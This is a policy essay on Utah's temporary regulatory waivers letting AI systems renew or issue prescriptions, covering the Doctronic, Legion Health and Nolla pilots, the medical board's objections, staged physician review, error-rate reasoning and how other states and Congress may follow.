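A staged trial is meant to limit the precedent by keeping the first acts few, temporary and closely watched. Utah is running several for AI systems that prescribe medicine. A state office can waive a rule for one company for up to 12 months and extend the waiver twice. The first clinical pilot, run by Doctronic, began in January 2026. Its chatbot renews prescriptions that a doctor has already written, for about 190 common drugs. PYMNTS's *States Move to License AI Doctors as the FDA Steps Back* reports that in April the state approved Legion Health to renew prescriptions for psychiatric drugs, with tighter restrictions. In September, Nolla Health launched a pilot in which its system issues first prescriptions for acne.

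The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy chose its first case much as a test-case lawyer would. Its *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that the office began with refills because they are a limited task with easily described risks. The office is also less willing to test uses where a wrong answer would be hard to undo.

Utah has tried to prevent the pilots from counting as formal precedents. An agreement covers one company and one product, and "grants nothing to anyone else". When it ends, the old rule applies again. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) adds that the state does not endorse the product, and that the company may not mention the agreement in its advertising without written approval.

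Because of these clauses, no other company can legally demand the same treatment. But the office also says it runs pilots mainly to learn whether the rules should change, so it clearly wants them to affect later decisions. The state also publicized the first pilot. In Utah Policy's *Utah and Doctronic announce groundbreaking partnership for AI prescription medication renewals*, the senator who sponsored the underlying law spoke of how "we lead the nation in responsible healthcare policy."

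People have described the Doctronic pilot in at least three ways. In a letter of 20 April, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) treated refills as clinical decisions that belong to licensed practitioners. It asked the state to suspend the programme, which the board had learned about only after it went live. The physician Eric Bressman told the Associated Press (2026) that the country had crossed a threshold by giving a medical licence to something that isn't human, whatever people call it. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy described the pilot more modestly. Pharmacists in most states can already give emergency refills based only on a record of what a patient has been taking, and the office's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) calls this "a pre-existing precedent" for renewals with limited information.

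As the office describes it, the chatbot does little that is new. The memorandum openly acknowledges that the comparison with a pharmacist fails in places, since a pharmacist talks to the patient face to face and may remember earlier prescriptions, and a chatbot can do neither. The choice of description affects what comes next, because the next step is more drugs on the list if the pilot is a kind of pharmacist's refill, but diagnosis if it is a medical licence.

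The pilots moved from refills to diagnosis within six months. On 21 April, the state refused to suspend Doctronic, and the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) reassured the board that the system was "strictly prohibited" from starting new prescriptions. That was true, but the prohibition did not limit the agreement with Nolla. The first pilot may not have caused the second, since the legislature created the office in 2024 to run pilots like these. Still, a reviewer in January could have predicted that companies would soon ask for more than refills. In April, Bressman's *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah* (2026) warned that the refills might seem a modest step but could preview the future of medical care.

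Nolla's pilot loosens supervision in three stages, as described in ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026):

| Stage | Patients | What physicians do |
|---|---|---|
| First | 100 | Approve every prescription before the patient gets it |
| Second | 500 | Review prescriptions daily, after the system has issued them |
| Third | No figure given | Review a sample every week |

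The state's own page describes a stricter first stage, in which two physicians approve each prescription, but looser later stages, with weekly reviews in the second and monthly audits in the third. In that version, the physicians and the system must also agree at least 95% of the time before the second stage can begin. In both versions, the pilot can advance only if the early results are good, and the office can stop it at any time.

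Nolla says clinicians have agreed with more than 96% of its system's recommendations. At exactly 96%, they would disagree with 20 of 500 prescriptions, and in the second stage they would find out only after the system had issued them. For acne creams this is probably tolerable. Rare but serious errors are harder to rule out. If none appears among the first 100 patients, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. If none appears among 500, it could still be as high as about 0.6%. Neither figure is much evidence of how the system would handle pills, severe acne or children, all of which the pilot excludes.

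An official in another state may hear only that Utah's AI treated 500 people without trouble. The Associated Press reported in July that Texas and Wyoming were also waiving rules for AI, and that lawmakers in Iowa, Idaho and elsewhere had introduced bills to license AI medical services. Many of the bills follow a template from the Cicero Institute, a think tank that favours AI, so its campaign may have influenced them more than Utah's example did. Its health policy director, Adam Meier, said that "whoever goes first is going to take the slings and arrows". If he is right, other states have a reason to let Utah take the criticism and then copy whatever survives it.

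A bill in Congress could make Utah's decision matter more. It would let AI systems prescribe approved drugs, but only if state law authorises the technology, according to the law firm Quarles' note *Utah Authorizes AI-Based Prescription Renewals*. If the bill passed, companies would rely on state approvals to get federal permission, and someone would have to decide whether a temporary waiver counts as state authorisation. For now, Utah can waive only its own rules. The law professor Sara Gerke told ASCO AI in Oncology that the Nolla pilot leaves open whether the system is a medical device that needs federal clearance.

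Refusing the pilots would also have set a precedent, and a harmful one if easier refills could prevent even a small share of the deaths linked to not taking medicines properly. The office's memorandum cites an estimate of about 125,000 such deaths among Americans each year. Bressman replies in the Associated Press report that Utah should have demanded data on refills before the launch instead of collecting it afterwards. For the first pilot, his argument is stronger, because other states were always going to look at how it began.

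The medical board's complaint seems to have changed how later pilots begin. The board now has a working group that comments on proposals before the state approves them, and Nolla worked with the board before launching. New applicants will also need a technical review by outside evaluators. If Utah's example spreads, these conditions may be the most valuable part of it, but they are also the easiest to leave out. A legislator elsewhere can copy the permission in one sentence, while the working group, the physicians and the monthly reports all require people and money.
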